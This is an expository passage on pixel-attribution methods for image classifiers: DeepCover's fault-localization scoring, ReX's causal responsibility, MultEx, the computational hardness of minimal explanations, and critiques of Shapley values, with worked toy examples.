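Suppose the classifier keeps its original label when 37% of the pixels are masked but not when 53% are. The first mutant masks 20% and keeps the label, the second masks 37% and keeps it, and the third masks 53% and loses it. The fourth goes back to 37%, and the procedure then alternates between the two shares. Real classifiers are less regular, because the outcome also depends on which pixels are randomly masked. But the numbers of kept and lost labels still have to be nearly equal, because each kept label raises the masked share by a sixth of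 the image, each lost label lowers it by the same amount, and the share has to stay between 0% and 100%. The exception is a classifier that gives the original label even to a completely masked image, since the procedure can then get stuck at full masking.

Sun and colleagues chose the three settings (a fifth, a sixth and 2,000) by experiment. They say other values work better for some images and warn that their choice may be overfitted.

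DeepCover masks individual pixels, which is the finest possible granularity, but it has to rank 50,176 pixels using only 2,000 yes-or-no results. Suppose 1,000 mutants keep the label and each shows about half of the image. A pixel with no effect will be visible in about 500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 16. Among tens of thousands of such pixels, a few will exceed 560 by chance and rank above pixels with a weak but real effect. This may partly explain why, in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) call the SFL ranking "much less precise" than one based on causal responsibility, although all three had helped to develop DeepCover.

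### Adding pixels until the label returns

DeepCover turns its ranking into an explanation with the greedy procedure from the ladybug example, restoring pixels in ranked order until the classifier gives the original label again. In the 2019 experiments, most images needed about 10% of their pixels restored. If the procedure checks the label after every pixel, that means about 5,000 runs of the classifier for a 224 by 224 image, more than twice as many as the ranking needed.

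The greedy step recovers some of the information that the scores lose by averaging. With the roles swapped, Ochiai gives the AND classifier, which needs the head together with the body or the legs, scores of 0.87, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.43, in the same order as for the OR classifier. The greedy step distinguishes the two classifiers because it tests each candidate set on the classifier. It returns the head alone for the OR classifier, and the head with either the body or the legs for the AND classifier.

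The result is sufficient however bad the ranking is, because the procedure stops only when the label returns. With the backwards Ochiai scores, the greedy step on the OR classifier restores the sky, the body and the legs before the label returns. These three regions are a sufficient set, but they cover three quarters of the image when one quarter would be enough. Finding a sufficient set is therefore no evidence that the ranking is good, though the size of the set is some evidence of the ranking's quality.

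Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a pixel added early can become redundant, so that the result is not minimal, but they think this is unlikely because higher-ranked pixels tend to be more important. Their argument is incomplete, because a highly ranked region can be redundant even when the ranking has no sampling error.

A photograph might have six regions: a cow's head, its body, its legs and three patches of grass. Suppose the classifier keeps the label if the head is visible with at least one patch of grass, or if the body is visible with the legs. Over all 64 masks, Ochiai with the roles swapped gives the head 0.84, the body and the legs 0.67 each, and each patch of grass 0.58. The greedy step restores the head, then the body, then the legs, and only then does the label return. The body and the legs are enough to restore it, so the explanation doesn't need the head, even though the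 head has the highest score. The head ranks first because it can produce the label with any of the three patches of grass, but the procedure stops before restoring any of them.

ReX, which *You Only Explain Once* (2023) describes as "formerly DeepCover", still uses the greedy step to extract explanations but ranks pixels by causal responsibility instead of statistical fault localization. Chockler and colleagues note that other attribution tools do not normally include such a step, so they applied it to every tool's ranking to compare explanation sizes.

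### How much SFL differs from RISE

SFL and RISE both score a pixel by how the classifier responds to random mutants of the image. According to Sun and colleagues, they differ in two ways. RISE averages the classifier's confidence, while DeepCover, which uses SFL, records only whether the label stays the same. RISE scores a pixel using only the mutants that show it, while DeepCover also counts the mutants that mask it.

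The second difference is minor. Every pixel goes through the same set of mutants, so the total numbers that keep and lose the label are the same for all pixels. Once we know how many mutants of each kind show a pixel, we can subtract to find how many mask it. The masked counts therefore add no information that could change the order of the pixels under any of the four formulas. On the toy classifiers, where every region is visible in exactly half of the mutants, the Ochiai scores are the RISE scores multiplied by a constant (0.89 for the OR classifier and 1.15 for the AND classifier).

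In a random sample of mutants, some pixels are visible more often than others, and the formulas handle this differently from RISE. RISE divides by how often a pixel should be visible on average, so a pixel that happens to appear in more mutants gets an inflated score. Tarantula corrects for this completely, because it ranks each pixel by what share of the mutants showing it keep the label, and Ochiai corrects for it in part. This could help to explain why DeepCover needs few mutants. When Sun and colleagues cut the number from 2,000 to 200, its explanations grew by only 3% of the image on average. But DeepCover and RISE also draw their masks differently, so the formula may not be the reason.

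Using only labels discards information about confidence. If masking some pixels lowers the confidence in "cow" from 0.80 to 0.30 and no other label overtakes it, DeepCover treats the mutant like the untouched photograph. If the confidence in "ladybug" drops from 0.46 to 0.44 and "leaf beetle" moves ahead, the mutant counts as a complete failure. A pixel that raises the confidence gets credit only in mutants where it changes which label ranks first. The balancing procedure reduces this problem by keeping the masked share near the level at which the label is about to change, where small contributions are most likely to change it. Pouget and colleagues say they use a pass-or-fail condition for simplicity, because SFL was designed for one, and that it could be relaxed.

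DeepCover works on classifiers that return only a label. Chockler and colleagues point out that a proprietary system need not reveal more. RISE cannot run in its usual form on such a system because there are no confidence scores to average.

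## How causal responsibility ranks pixels

LIME, SHAP, RISE and SFL all score a pixel by averaging or counting over many mutants. Causal responsibility instead depends on the size of the smallest set of pixels that includes the given pixel and determines the label. The idea comes from the theory of actual causality, which studies what caused a particular event rather than what usually causes events of that kind. ReX, the successor to DeepCover, ranks pixels by their causal responsibility.

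### Actual causes and the degree of responsibility

The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, which says that X caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without X. This test fails when causes are redundant. If a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, the votes caused the win, but no single vote passes the test, because the candidate would still have won 10 to 1 if any one voter had switched sides.

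Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl fixed the test by allowing a contingency, which is a change to some of the other circumstances. A vote is a cause if some contingency leaves the result unchanged but makes it depend on that vote. If five of the other ten voters switch sides, the candidate still wins 6 to 5, but changing the vote in question would then reverse the result.

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern used this definition to define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the size of the smallest contingency. In the 11–0 election k is 5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election every vote for the winner is decisive without any contingency, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. A vote for the loser did not cause the win, so its degree is 0.

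A later version of the definition, set out by Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, allows several events to form a cause together. A set of events is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

- The events and the outcome all happened.
- Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other facts held as they were.
- No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

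In the 11–0 election, any six votes form a cause. A vote's degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest cause that includes it, so each vote's degree is again 1/6. If the second condition requires holding other facts fixed, the number of those facts is added to the size of the cause before dividing.

Holding facts fixed matters when one cause keeps another from taking effect. In a well-known example that Chockler and Halpern repeat, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it. Her throw is still a cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle shatters only if she throws.

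### A classifier as a causal model

Chockler and colleagues apply this theory to images with a two-level causal model. The first level has one variable for each pixel, equal to 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. The second level is a single variable O, equal to 1 if the classifier gives the mutant the original image's label and 0 otherwise.

The model assumes that pixels are causally independent, meaning that setting some of them does not affect the others. One pixel therefore cannot block another the way Suzy's rock blocked Billy's, so there is nothing to hold fixed. Causes can then be found by searching through sets of pixels.

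Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) defend the assumption in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* by arguing that covering a cat's ear doesn't change the pixels that show the eye, even though the two usually appear together. A photograph in which somebody stands in front of the subject is also a valid image, and its uncovered pixels are unchanged. Pixels are strongly correlated because photographs show real objects, but masking only breaks the correlation. The assumption is therefore weaker than statistical independence between features, which Lundberg and Lee had to assume for SHAP's fixed masking values.

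This defence works for masking, where the tool sets every pixel itself. It doesn't address a separate problem for every method that masks pixels, which is that a classifier may not treat a mostly black mutant the way it treats an ordinary photograph.

Chockler and colleagues say that independence may fail for concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named concepts and then derive the label from them, and for other models said to learn causes and not just correlations. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening also exclude tabular and spectral data. Chockler and Halpern are more doubtful that independence holds for images. They imagine two pixels coupled so that switching on the first turns off the second, and write that there "may well be some causal connection between pixels". They think no current method accounts for such connections. The journal version of *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*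 (2026) refers readers to Chockler and Halpern's paper for a fuller discussion but states more firmly that independence is accurate for images.

### How ReX builds a ranking

Calculating the exact responsibility of every pixel would mean testing every set of pixels, so ReX works from large regions down to small ones:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible and masked rectangles. The fully masked image is left out and the label of the full image is already known, so this takes 14 runs.
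3. Give each rectangle a degree of responsibility, based on which combinations keep the label.
4. Take a combination that keeps the label, cut its rectangles into four in turn, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the pieces.
5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same responsibility.
6. Divide each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels.
7. Repeat the whole process from 20 random starts and add up each pixel's shares.
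8. Rank the pixels by their totals and extract an explanation with the same greedy procedure as DeepCover.

When the label depends on two rectangles together, ReX keeps the first visible in step 4 while it refines the second, then swaps them. If it masked one while cutting up the other, no piece could restore the label. The visible rectangle gains no responsibility while the other is being refined.

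The random starts reduce the influence of any one set of cuts. If the decisive pixels lie in the middle of the image and the first cuts run through them, all four rectangles are equally important. This doesn't help locate the evidence, so ReX has to start again with different cuts.

Step 6 divides each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels, so a pixel's final score is not a degree of responsibility. If two rectangles of 500 pixels each are sufficient together but not separately, and each has a responsibility of 1/2, each pixel scores 1/1,000. This is one over the number of pixels in the sufficient set, so pixels in smaller sufficient sets score higher. When the rectangles differ in size, the scores only approximate this fraction, and pixels in the smaller rectangle score higher.

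In an idealised case where one equal quarter keeps the label at every cut, ReX narrows 50,176 pixels to about three in seven cuts. This takes 98 runs of the classifier per start, or 1,960 for 20 starts, which is almost the same as DeepCover's 2,000 mutants. But DeepCover spreads its masks over the whole image, while ReX uses most of its runs inside regions that have already kept the label. This may be much of the reason why the causal ranking was more precise than the SFL one.

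ReX saves tests by assuming that the pixels with the highest responsibility lie in the rectangles with the highest responsibility. Chockler and colleagues concede that this can fail if an important pixel is surrounded by unimportant ones, particularly in adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the classifier, but they say they do not encounter this in practice. However, such a failure would be hard to detect from ReX's output, because ReX runs no further tests inside a rectangle it has dropped, and only another random start can recover the missed pixels.

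### A bus with a person in front of it

Causal ranking began with CET (Compositional Explanation Tool), the 2021 forerunner of ReX. Chockler and colleagues built it because existing tools did badly on partly hidden objects, when something in the foreground split the evidence into separate patches. ReX's *Background information* page lists the tool in that year's conference paper as DC-Causal.

The 2026 journal paper traces ReX on a photograph of this kind, which shows a person in front of the middle of a bus. ResNet50 still labels it "bus". ReX cuts the photograph into four sections and runs the classifier on combinations of them. Some combinations keep the label "bus" and others lose it. ReX then divides the sections that contribute to keeping the label into smaller ones.

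After one start, the map shows roughly where the evidence lies, but it is blocky. With more starts, two peaks appear, one on each side of the person. By 100 starts, the highest peak is around the bus's rear tyre, and the other is lower but still visible.

The map after 30 starts yielded two explanations. One is a connected patch around the rear tyre. The other contains the front tyre and a very small rectangle of the rear one, which suggests that the front tyre isn't quite sufficient by itself.

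ReX's default settings probably help the rear tyre dominate the map. After each round of tests, ReX refines only the smallest combination that keeps the label, so each start tends to follow one sufficient set and drop the others. A larger sufficient set gets into the map only when the random cuts favour it.

### Two definitions, two rankings

Step 3 can use either of two definitions of responsibility, which rank regions differently. The 2021 paper defines responsibility using contingencies. A region causes the label if there is a set of other regions such that masking any or all of them leaves the label unchanged, but masking all of them together with the region changes it. If the smallest such set has k members, the region's responsibility is 1/(k + 1).

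The 2026 journal paper defines "sufficient responsibility" instead. An explanation is a minimal sufficient set, and a region's score is one over the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. A region that belongs to no explanation gets 0.

The two versions of responsibility score the head differently for the toy OR classifier from the cow photograph. This classifier's explanations are the head (A) alone and the body (B) with the legs (C), so sufficient responsibility is 1 for the head and 1/2 for each of the others. The contingency version gives all three regions 1/2, because each needs a contingency of one region. Masking the head removes the label only if another region, such as the body, is masked too, and masking the body or the legs removes it only if the head is masked too.

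The AND classifier has two explanations, the head with the body and the head with the legs, so all three regions get a sufficient responsibility of 1/2. Masking the head alone loses the label, so its contingency score is 1. The body becomes decisive only when the legs are masked, and vice versa, so each scores 1/2. The sky (D) always gets 0.

| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient responsibility, OR classifier | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
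| Sufficient responsibility, AND classifier | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Contingency responsibility, OR classifier | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Contingency responsibility, AND classifier | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Both definitions distinguish the two classifiers, which Shapley values and equally weighted LIME cannot do. A region and its smallest contingency together form a minimal necessary set, so the contingency version is one over the size of the smallest such set that contains the region. The scores swap because the necessary sets of the OR classifier are the sufficient sets of the AND classifier, and vice versa.

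Both versions also follow from the same theory of causation, applied to different starting points. The minimal necessary sets are the causes of the label in the full photograph, and the minimal sufficient sets are the causes of the label's absence in a fully masked image. Chockler and colleagues prove the second equivalence, provided that the classifier doesn't already assign the label to the fully masked image. If it does, the explanation is the empty set.

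However, each version of responsibility ties all three regions on one of the classifiers. Sufficient responsibility ranks the head no higher than the body on the AND classifier, even though the image loses its label without the head. Shapley values rank the head first on both classifiers. A tie can also make the extracted explanation too large. If the greedy procedure happens to restore the body and the legs before the head, it returns three regions when two would be enough.

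The versions also treat redundancy differently. Each of the four patches in the starfish photograph is sufficient alone, so each has a sufficient responsibility of 1, however many others there are. The contingency version gives each patch 1/4, because a patch is decisive only once we mask the other three. In the election, both versions give each voter 1/6 after an 11–0 win. After a 6–5 win, the contingency score rises to 1, but the sufficient score stays at 1/6 because it still takes six votes to win. Sufficient responsibility therefore does not reflect that a vote counts for more in a close election. This does little harm if the aim is to find small sufficient sets, but it makes the scores a poor guide to which pixels are necessary for the classification.

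Neither version accounts for how many sets a region belongs to. In the six-region photograph from the discussion of DeepCover, the classifier keeps the label if the head is visible with any of three patches of grass, or if the body is visible with the legs. Every region belongs to an explanation of size two, so sufficient responsibility gives all six regions 1/2, including the grass. The contingency version gives 1/2 to the head, body and legs and 1/4 to each patch of grass. Ochiai put the head clearly first because it counts every mask in which the head helps.

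### Which version ReX computes

The 2026 journal paper is inconsistent on this point. Its pseudocode finds the mutant with the fewest masked regions among those that show a given region and keep the label. It sets k to that number of masked regions and the given region's responsibility to 1/(k + 1). By itself, this gives every region a responsibility of 1, because the unmasked image qualifies with k = 0. The text adds that masking the region in the chosen mutant must change the label. With that condition, the procedure appears to compute the contingency version. The 2021 paper contains the same pseudocode, which was probably left unchanged when the definition changed.

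But the journal paper also gives an example in which the label depends on both rectangles on the left side of the image, and each gets a responsibility of 0.5. This matches only the sufficient version. Under the contingency version, both would get 1, because masking either one changes the label. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) likewise gives each part 1/5 in its summary of ReX if the smallest set that keeps the label has five parts.

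The program's documentation supports the same conclusion. ReX's *resp_maps* page lists a function that computes responsibility from a single mutant, and another that updates the maps using all the mutants that keep the label. One such mutant is enough to compute the sufficient version, which only requires counting the visible regions, while the contingency version also needs a mutant that loses the label. ReX therefore probably computes sufficient responsibility, but the page does not give the formula, and this has not been confirmed against the source code. Anyone who reimplements the method from the journal paper should follow the definition rather than the pseudocode.

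### Necessary, complete and confident explanations

An explanation in ReX's basic sense only has to put the original label first. A classifier with 1,000 labels can do that with very little confidence. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet50 labels a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. ReX finds a very small sufficient set, on which the label still comes first but the confidence is only 0.04. Kelly and Chockler warn that allowing such a large drop can lead to low-quality explanations, and they define several stricter kinds:

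- A necessary explanation is a minimal necessary set.
- A complete explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary.
- A δ-confident explanation keeps at least a share δ of the original confidence. With δ = 0.5, a sufficient set for the washbasin would need a confidence of 0.3.
- A 1-complete explanation is complete and has the same confidence as the original image.

The algorithm for finding a complete explanation goes down ReX's ranking, adding each pixel to a masked image and masking the same pixel in the original. It stops when the first image has the original label with enough confidence and the second has a different label. Like the basic greedy procedure, this can leave redundant pixels in the result.

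For the washbasin, ResNet50 has a confidence of 0.757 on the complete explanation, higher than on the whole photograph. With these pixels masked, it labels the rest "toilet seat". To bring the confidence back down to 0.6, the algorithm has to add what Kelly and Chockler call adjustment pixels, until 82% of the image is visible. ResNet50 also labels the adjustment pixels alone "washbasin", even though adding them to the complete explanation lowers its confidence.

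How much of the image a classifier needs therefore depends heavily on whether it must only keep its original label or also match its original confidence. Across three networks and three datasets, ReX's sufficient sets, which preserve the label, covered about 4% of the image on average, but matching the original confidence took about 53%.

The label a network gives after a complete explanation is masked can also be informative. Masking the complete explanation for "colobus", a kind of monkey, changed ResNet50's label to "guenon", another kind. The masked pixels were around the muzzle. The network could still recognise a monkey without them, so it apparently used them to tell the two kinds apart. The results are harder to interpret when the original label is wrong. MobileNet, a smaller network, mislabelled one photograph "ox" with a confidence of 0.29, and masking the complete explanation changed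 the label to "moped".

All these sets depend on the masking value, which is 0 by default in ReX. Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter kind of sufficient explanation, which must keep the label under several kinds of masking, for example when its pixels are pasted over different photographs. Such an explanation would depend less on one arbitrary choice of background.

Labels that report an absence pose a more basic difficulty. Chockler and Halpern discuss a classifier that labels a brain scan "no tumour". A tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so every pixel is equally important and there is no obvious ranking from which to extract an explanation. A fully masked scan may also be labelled "no tumour", in which case the explanation is the empty set. They argue that the causal definition still works if we restrict the images we consider, for instance to variations in the most suspicious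 regions. ReX's publication list includes a 2025 paper on negative classifications in tumour diagnosis whose algorithm uses ReX explanations.

### Images with several explanations

Many photographs, like the one of the starfish with its four sufficient patches, contain more evidence than the classifier needs. In Chockler and Halpern's example of a cat, the ears and nose might be sufficient for the label, but so might the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur.

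An image can, in principle, have an enormous number of explanations. Suppose a classifier labels an image "green" if at least half of its pixels are green, and the image has four pixels, all green. Any two pixels are then sufficient and no single pixel is, so there are six explanations. An image with n pixels can have as many explanations as there are ways to choose half its pixels. Most of these overlap, so counting separate explanations is more useful.

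Chockler and colleagues developed a tool called MultEx to find several explanations for the same image. It starts from ReX's responsibility map and shows the classifier only the pixels inside a small circle at a random position. If the classifier doesn't give the original label, MultEx enlarges the circle a few times, then moves it towards pixels with higher responsibility and tries again. Once the label returns, it removes redundant pixels with the greedy procedure. After many such searches, it selects explanations that don't overlap by more than a set amount.

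MultEx was run with ResNet50 on 3,923 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with no overlap allowed between explanations. It found at least two explanations for 3,590 of the photographs, and most commonly three. When each explanation had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, 1,871 photographs still had more than one. The search is heuristic, so the true numbers may be higher. These counts show that redundancy is normal for this network, and that a map with a single peak can leave out pixels that would have produced the label by themselves.

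Looking for further explanations can also reveal errors. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MultEx found three explanations. Two included part of the racket and had a confidence of about 0.23. The third was part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A tool that returned only one explanation might have shown the racket and reassured the user. The third explanation shows that the network labels this part of the shorts "racket" when the rest of the image is masked, but not how much the shorts contribute when the racket is also visible.

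## What can be proved about pixel rankings

ReX approximates pixel responsibility because the exact values would take too long to compute. Chockler and colleagues prove this in the 2026 journal paper for both minimal sufficient sets and sufficient responsibility.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

Checking that a proposed set of 500 pixels is sufficient takes one run of the classifier with all other pixels masked. To check that the set is also minimal, we have to show that none of the roughly 2^500 smaller sets inside it is sufficient. Removing one pixel at a time is not enough, because a classifier can stop predicting the label when one pixel is masked and predict it again when a second is masked too.

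Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is a minimal sufficient set is co-NP-complete. A yes-or-no question is in co-NP if every "no" has a short proof that is quick to check. Here the proof is a smaller sufficient set, and running the classifier once confirms that it is sufficient. "Complete" means that a fast method for this question would give a fast method for every question in co-NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

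The proof turns a known hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula is false for every way of setting its variables to true or false, into a question about pixels. It uses an artificial classifier with one pixel per variable, where a visible pixel means "true" and a masked one means "false". The classifier keeps the label if either the formula is true or all pixels are visible, but not both. If the formula can never be true, only the complete image keeps the label, so the set of all pixels is a minimal sufficient set. If the formula is true for some partly masked image, its visible pixels are a smaller sufficient set. If the formula is true only when every pixel is visible, the complete image loses the label, so the set of all pixels is not sufficient. The set of all pixels is therefore a minimal sufficient set exactly when the formula can never be true.

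Query-only methods face a limit that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Suppose a classifier keeps the label on the complete image and possibly on one other mutant. If every mutant tried so far has lost the label, any untried one could still keep it, so a method must try them all to be certain whether such a mutant exists. With 20 regions, each either kept or masked, that takes about a million runs.

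Computing sufficient responsibility is complete for the class FP^NP[log n]. This class contains whatever a fast program could compute with the help of an imaginary device that solves NP problems instantly, if the number of questions it put to the device grew only with the logarithm of the input size. Binary search can find the size of the smallest sufficient set within that limit. For an image of 50,176 pixels, it needs about 16 questions of the form "is there a sufficient set of at most this size?", but each question is itself a hard problem. To show that computing sufficient responsibility is as hard as any problem in the class, Chockler and colleagues use a reduction from the problem of finding the fewest variables that must be true to make a formula true.

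The binary search works for the smallest sufficient set in the image, and that set is always minimal. But the responsibility of a particular pixel depends on whether some minimal set contains it, and checking whether a candidate set is minimal is the same co-NP-complete problem as before. A single pixel's responsibility may therefore be harder to compute than the theorem states.

These are worst-case results about classifiers built to be difficult. They don't establish that a trained network is hard to explain on an ordinary photograph, or measure how far an approximation falls from the exact answer. Chockler and colleagues also prove that the number of runs ReX needs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels, though this doesn't limit the error in the ranking. With four rectangles per cut and 20 random starts, the bound is on the order of 16 million runs for a 224 by 224 image,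 but ReX normally stops much earlier.

### Classifiers that lose a label when they see more

A classifier is monotone if revealing more of the original image never makes it lose the original label. For such a classifier, checking that the 500 pixels are minimal takes 500 runs, each with a different pixel removed. This is enough because if a smaller set inside the 500 were sufficient, adding pixels back until only one was missing would keep the label. With a monotone classifier, the greedy procedure could also use a binary search down the ranking to find the point where the label returns. This would take about 16 runs, instead of the roughly 5,000 that DeepCover can take.

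Finding the smallest sufficient set remains hard even for monotone classifiers. For example, a classifier might keep its label exactly when at least one pixel from each pair on a list is visible. This classifier is monotone, but finding its smallest sufficient set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

Real image classifiers are not monotone, since revealing more pixels can remove a label. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that ResNet50 labels "ladybug". When they revealed a few more pixels of the same photograph, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. They give the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another. ResNet50 labels the complete photograph "ladybug" again.

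"Sufficient" therefore has a weaker and a stricter meaning. ReX requires only that the classifier keep its label when everything outside the set is masked, and the ladybug set meets this condition. Kelly and Chockler also formulate a stricter condition, which the ladybug set fails: the classifier must keep its label whichever other pixels are visible. The two conditions are equivalent for a monotone classifier.

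Logic-based explanations, which come from research on automated reasoning, let the remaining features take any values, not just their original or masked ones. Kelly and Chockler note that these explanations can be computed efficiently only for models with properties such as monotonicity or linearity, which image classifiers lack. Chockler and colleagues add that explanations of images are much less intuitive when a set of pixels must work whatever the other pixels contain.

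Explanation size uses the weaker meaning, so a ranking can have a very small explanation size even if adding a few pixels to the explaining set would change the classifier's prediction.

### When one ranking is best at every size

Suppose we could find, for every number n, the set of n pixels that gives the highest confidence when everything else is masked. Møller and colleagues prove that if these best sets are nested, so that each contains the next smaller one, a single ranking is best at every size.

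When the best sets of each size are nested, a ranking can start with the best single pixel, then add the other pixel in the best pair, and so on. The first n pixels of this ranking are always the best set of size n, so the first n pixels of any other ranking cannot give a higher confidence. Its insertion curve is therefore at least as high as any other ranking's at every point, which means its insertion score is at least as high too.

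Nesting holds when the output is a sum of separate contributions from each pixel, because the best n pixels are then the n with the largest contributions. If pixels interact, it can fail. Suppose a classifier has these confidences in "cow" for three regions:

| Visible | none | head | body | legs | head, body | head, legs | body, legs | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

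The best single region is the head, but the best pair is the body and legs. A ranking that starts with the head reaches 0.60 with one region and 0.70 with two. A ranking that starts with the body and then the legs reaches 0.20 with one region and 0.90 with two. No ranking reaches both 0.60 with one region and 0.90 with two, so none is best at every size.

The insertion score averages over sizes, and it is higher for the ranking that puts the head first, 0.60 to 0.53, but someone who wanted to show exactly two regions should choose the other ranking. A third order (body, head, legs) has the best deletion score of any ranking (0.47) and the worst insertion score (also 0.47).

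Møller and colleagues call the nesting condition "monotonicity", but a classifier can be monotone without satisfying it. In the table, revealing a region never lowers the confidence, yet the best sets aren't nested. The starfish photograph, which has four separate sufficient patches, suggests how nesting could fail in practice. One patch might give the highest confidence when only a few pixels are visible, and a different patch when more are.

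### What a score cannot reveal about a classifier

Even an exact score may not answer the question a user has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study questions about small changes to a feature, such as whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise the classifier's output. Their theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties:

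- Completeness (Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy): the scores add up to the output on the image minus the average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the classifier is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole classifier.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The difficulty is already visible with a single pixel. Suppose its brightness is 0.8, the baseline is black (0), and the classifier ignores all other pixels. Completeness and linearity then force the pixel's score to be the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Three invented classifiers show what this leaves out:

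| Output at 0.8 | Output at 0 | Behaviour near 0.8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | Flat | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | Rising steeply | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Flat | 0 |

The first two get the same score although they react differently to a slight change in brightness. The first and third react identically near 0.8 but get different scores because they differ at black, far from 0.8.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. For any behaviour near the original value and any score, they construct a classifier that has both. When a user relies only on the score to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, the user's worst-case success rates on the two kinds, each taken over all classifiers of that kind, sum to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

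The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the small range of values in question, as a black baseline does for most pixels. It also assumes that the set of possible classifiers includes functions that behave as specified within the range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that this is unsurprising, since nobody expects a linear summary to capture a highly nonlinear model. It gives a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features to avoid the problem. But the functions that Bilodeau and colleagues construct can also be simple, as the two linear pieces show. They also prove that, for the one-variable functions axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a and under a condition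 on the baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the function at least a quarter of the time.

Several things escape the theorem. For linear models, the scores are correct. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient answers the question perfectly, because it depends only on the classifier's behaviour at the image itself. A user can also change the feature and run the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the output changes at most L times as fast as the feature, then n random changes of size up to δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability at least

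1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report an effect that doesn't exist. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 92%. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features changed together, and for ten pixels it is already about 20,000 runs.

LIME, RISE, SFL and causal responsibility are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them, but they may still be unreliable. In experiments on three sets of small images, Bilodeau and colleagues found that LIME and the gradient, like SHAP and integrated gradients, did little better than guessing. These experiments used small convolutional networks from 2022 and changed one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range, so they are weak evidence about methods that score regions by masking them.

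The effect of masking a pixel is a different question from the one in the theorem. In the one-pixel example, the score of 0.5 is exactly how much the output falls when black replaces the pixel. But interactions between regions can make scores misleading about masking too. The OR and AND classifiers, for example, have identical Shapley values, so those values don't show whether the head is sufficient.

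Completeness and linearity also cannot justify choosing a black baseline, or any other, because methods like integrated gradients satisfy both axioms for every baseline. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) separates the choice of baseline from the choice of path between the baseline and the image. Changing the baseline changes the total to be divided among the pixels, while changing only the path moves credit from some pixels to others, or moves none if the pixels don't interact.

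### The dispute over Shapley values and relevance

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva first argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that Shapley values can be wrong about which features matter at all. Under the logic-based definition they use, a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They compare relevance with exact Shapley values, so sampling error cannot explain any disagreement.

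*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) contains their smallest example, a model with two features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0. The case to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the output is 1. Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees this output, but fixing x₂ = 1 does not, because the output is 3/2 when x₁ = 0. So x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

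To calculate the Shapley values, let v be the average output over all values of the features that are not fixed:

| Fixed | none | x₁ | x₂ | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 3/4 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 |

Fixing x₁ raises v by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers v by 1/4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0, even though x₁ determines the output. Fixing x₂, which is irrelevant to the output, raises v by 1/2 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/4, the entire change in v from fixing both features.

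The same thing can happen with a classifier whose output is only 0 or 1. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes one with four features that outputs 1 only if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. Fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 0 guarantees that output whatever x₁ is, so x₁ is irrelevant. Yet x₁ has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the other three.

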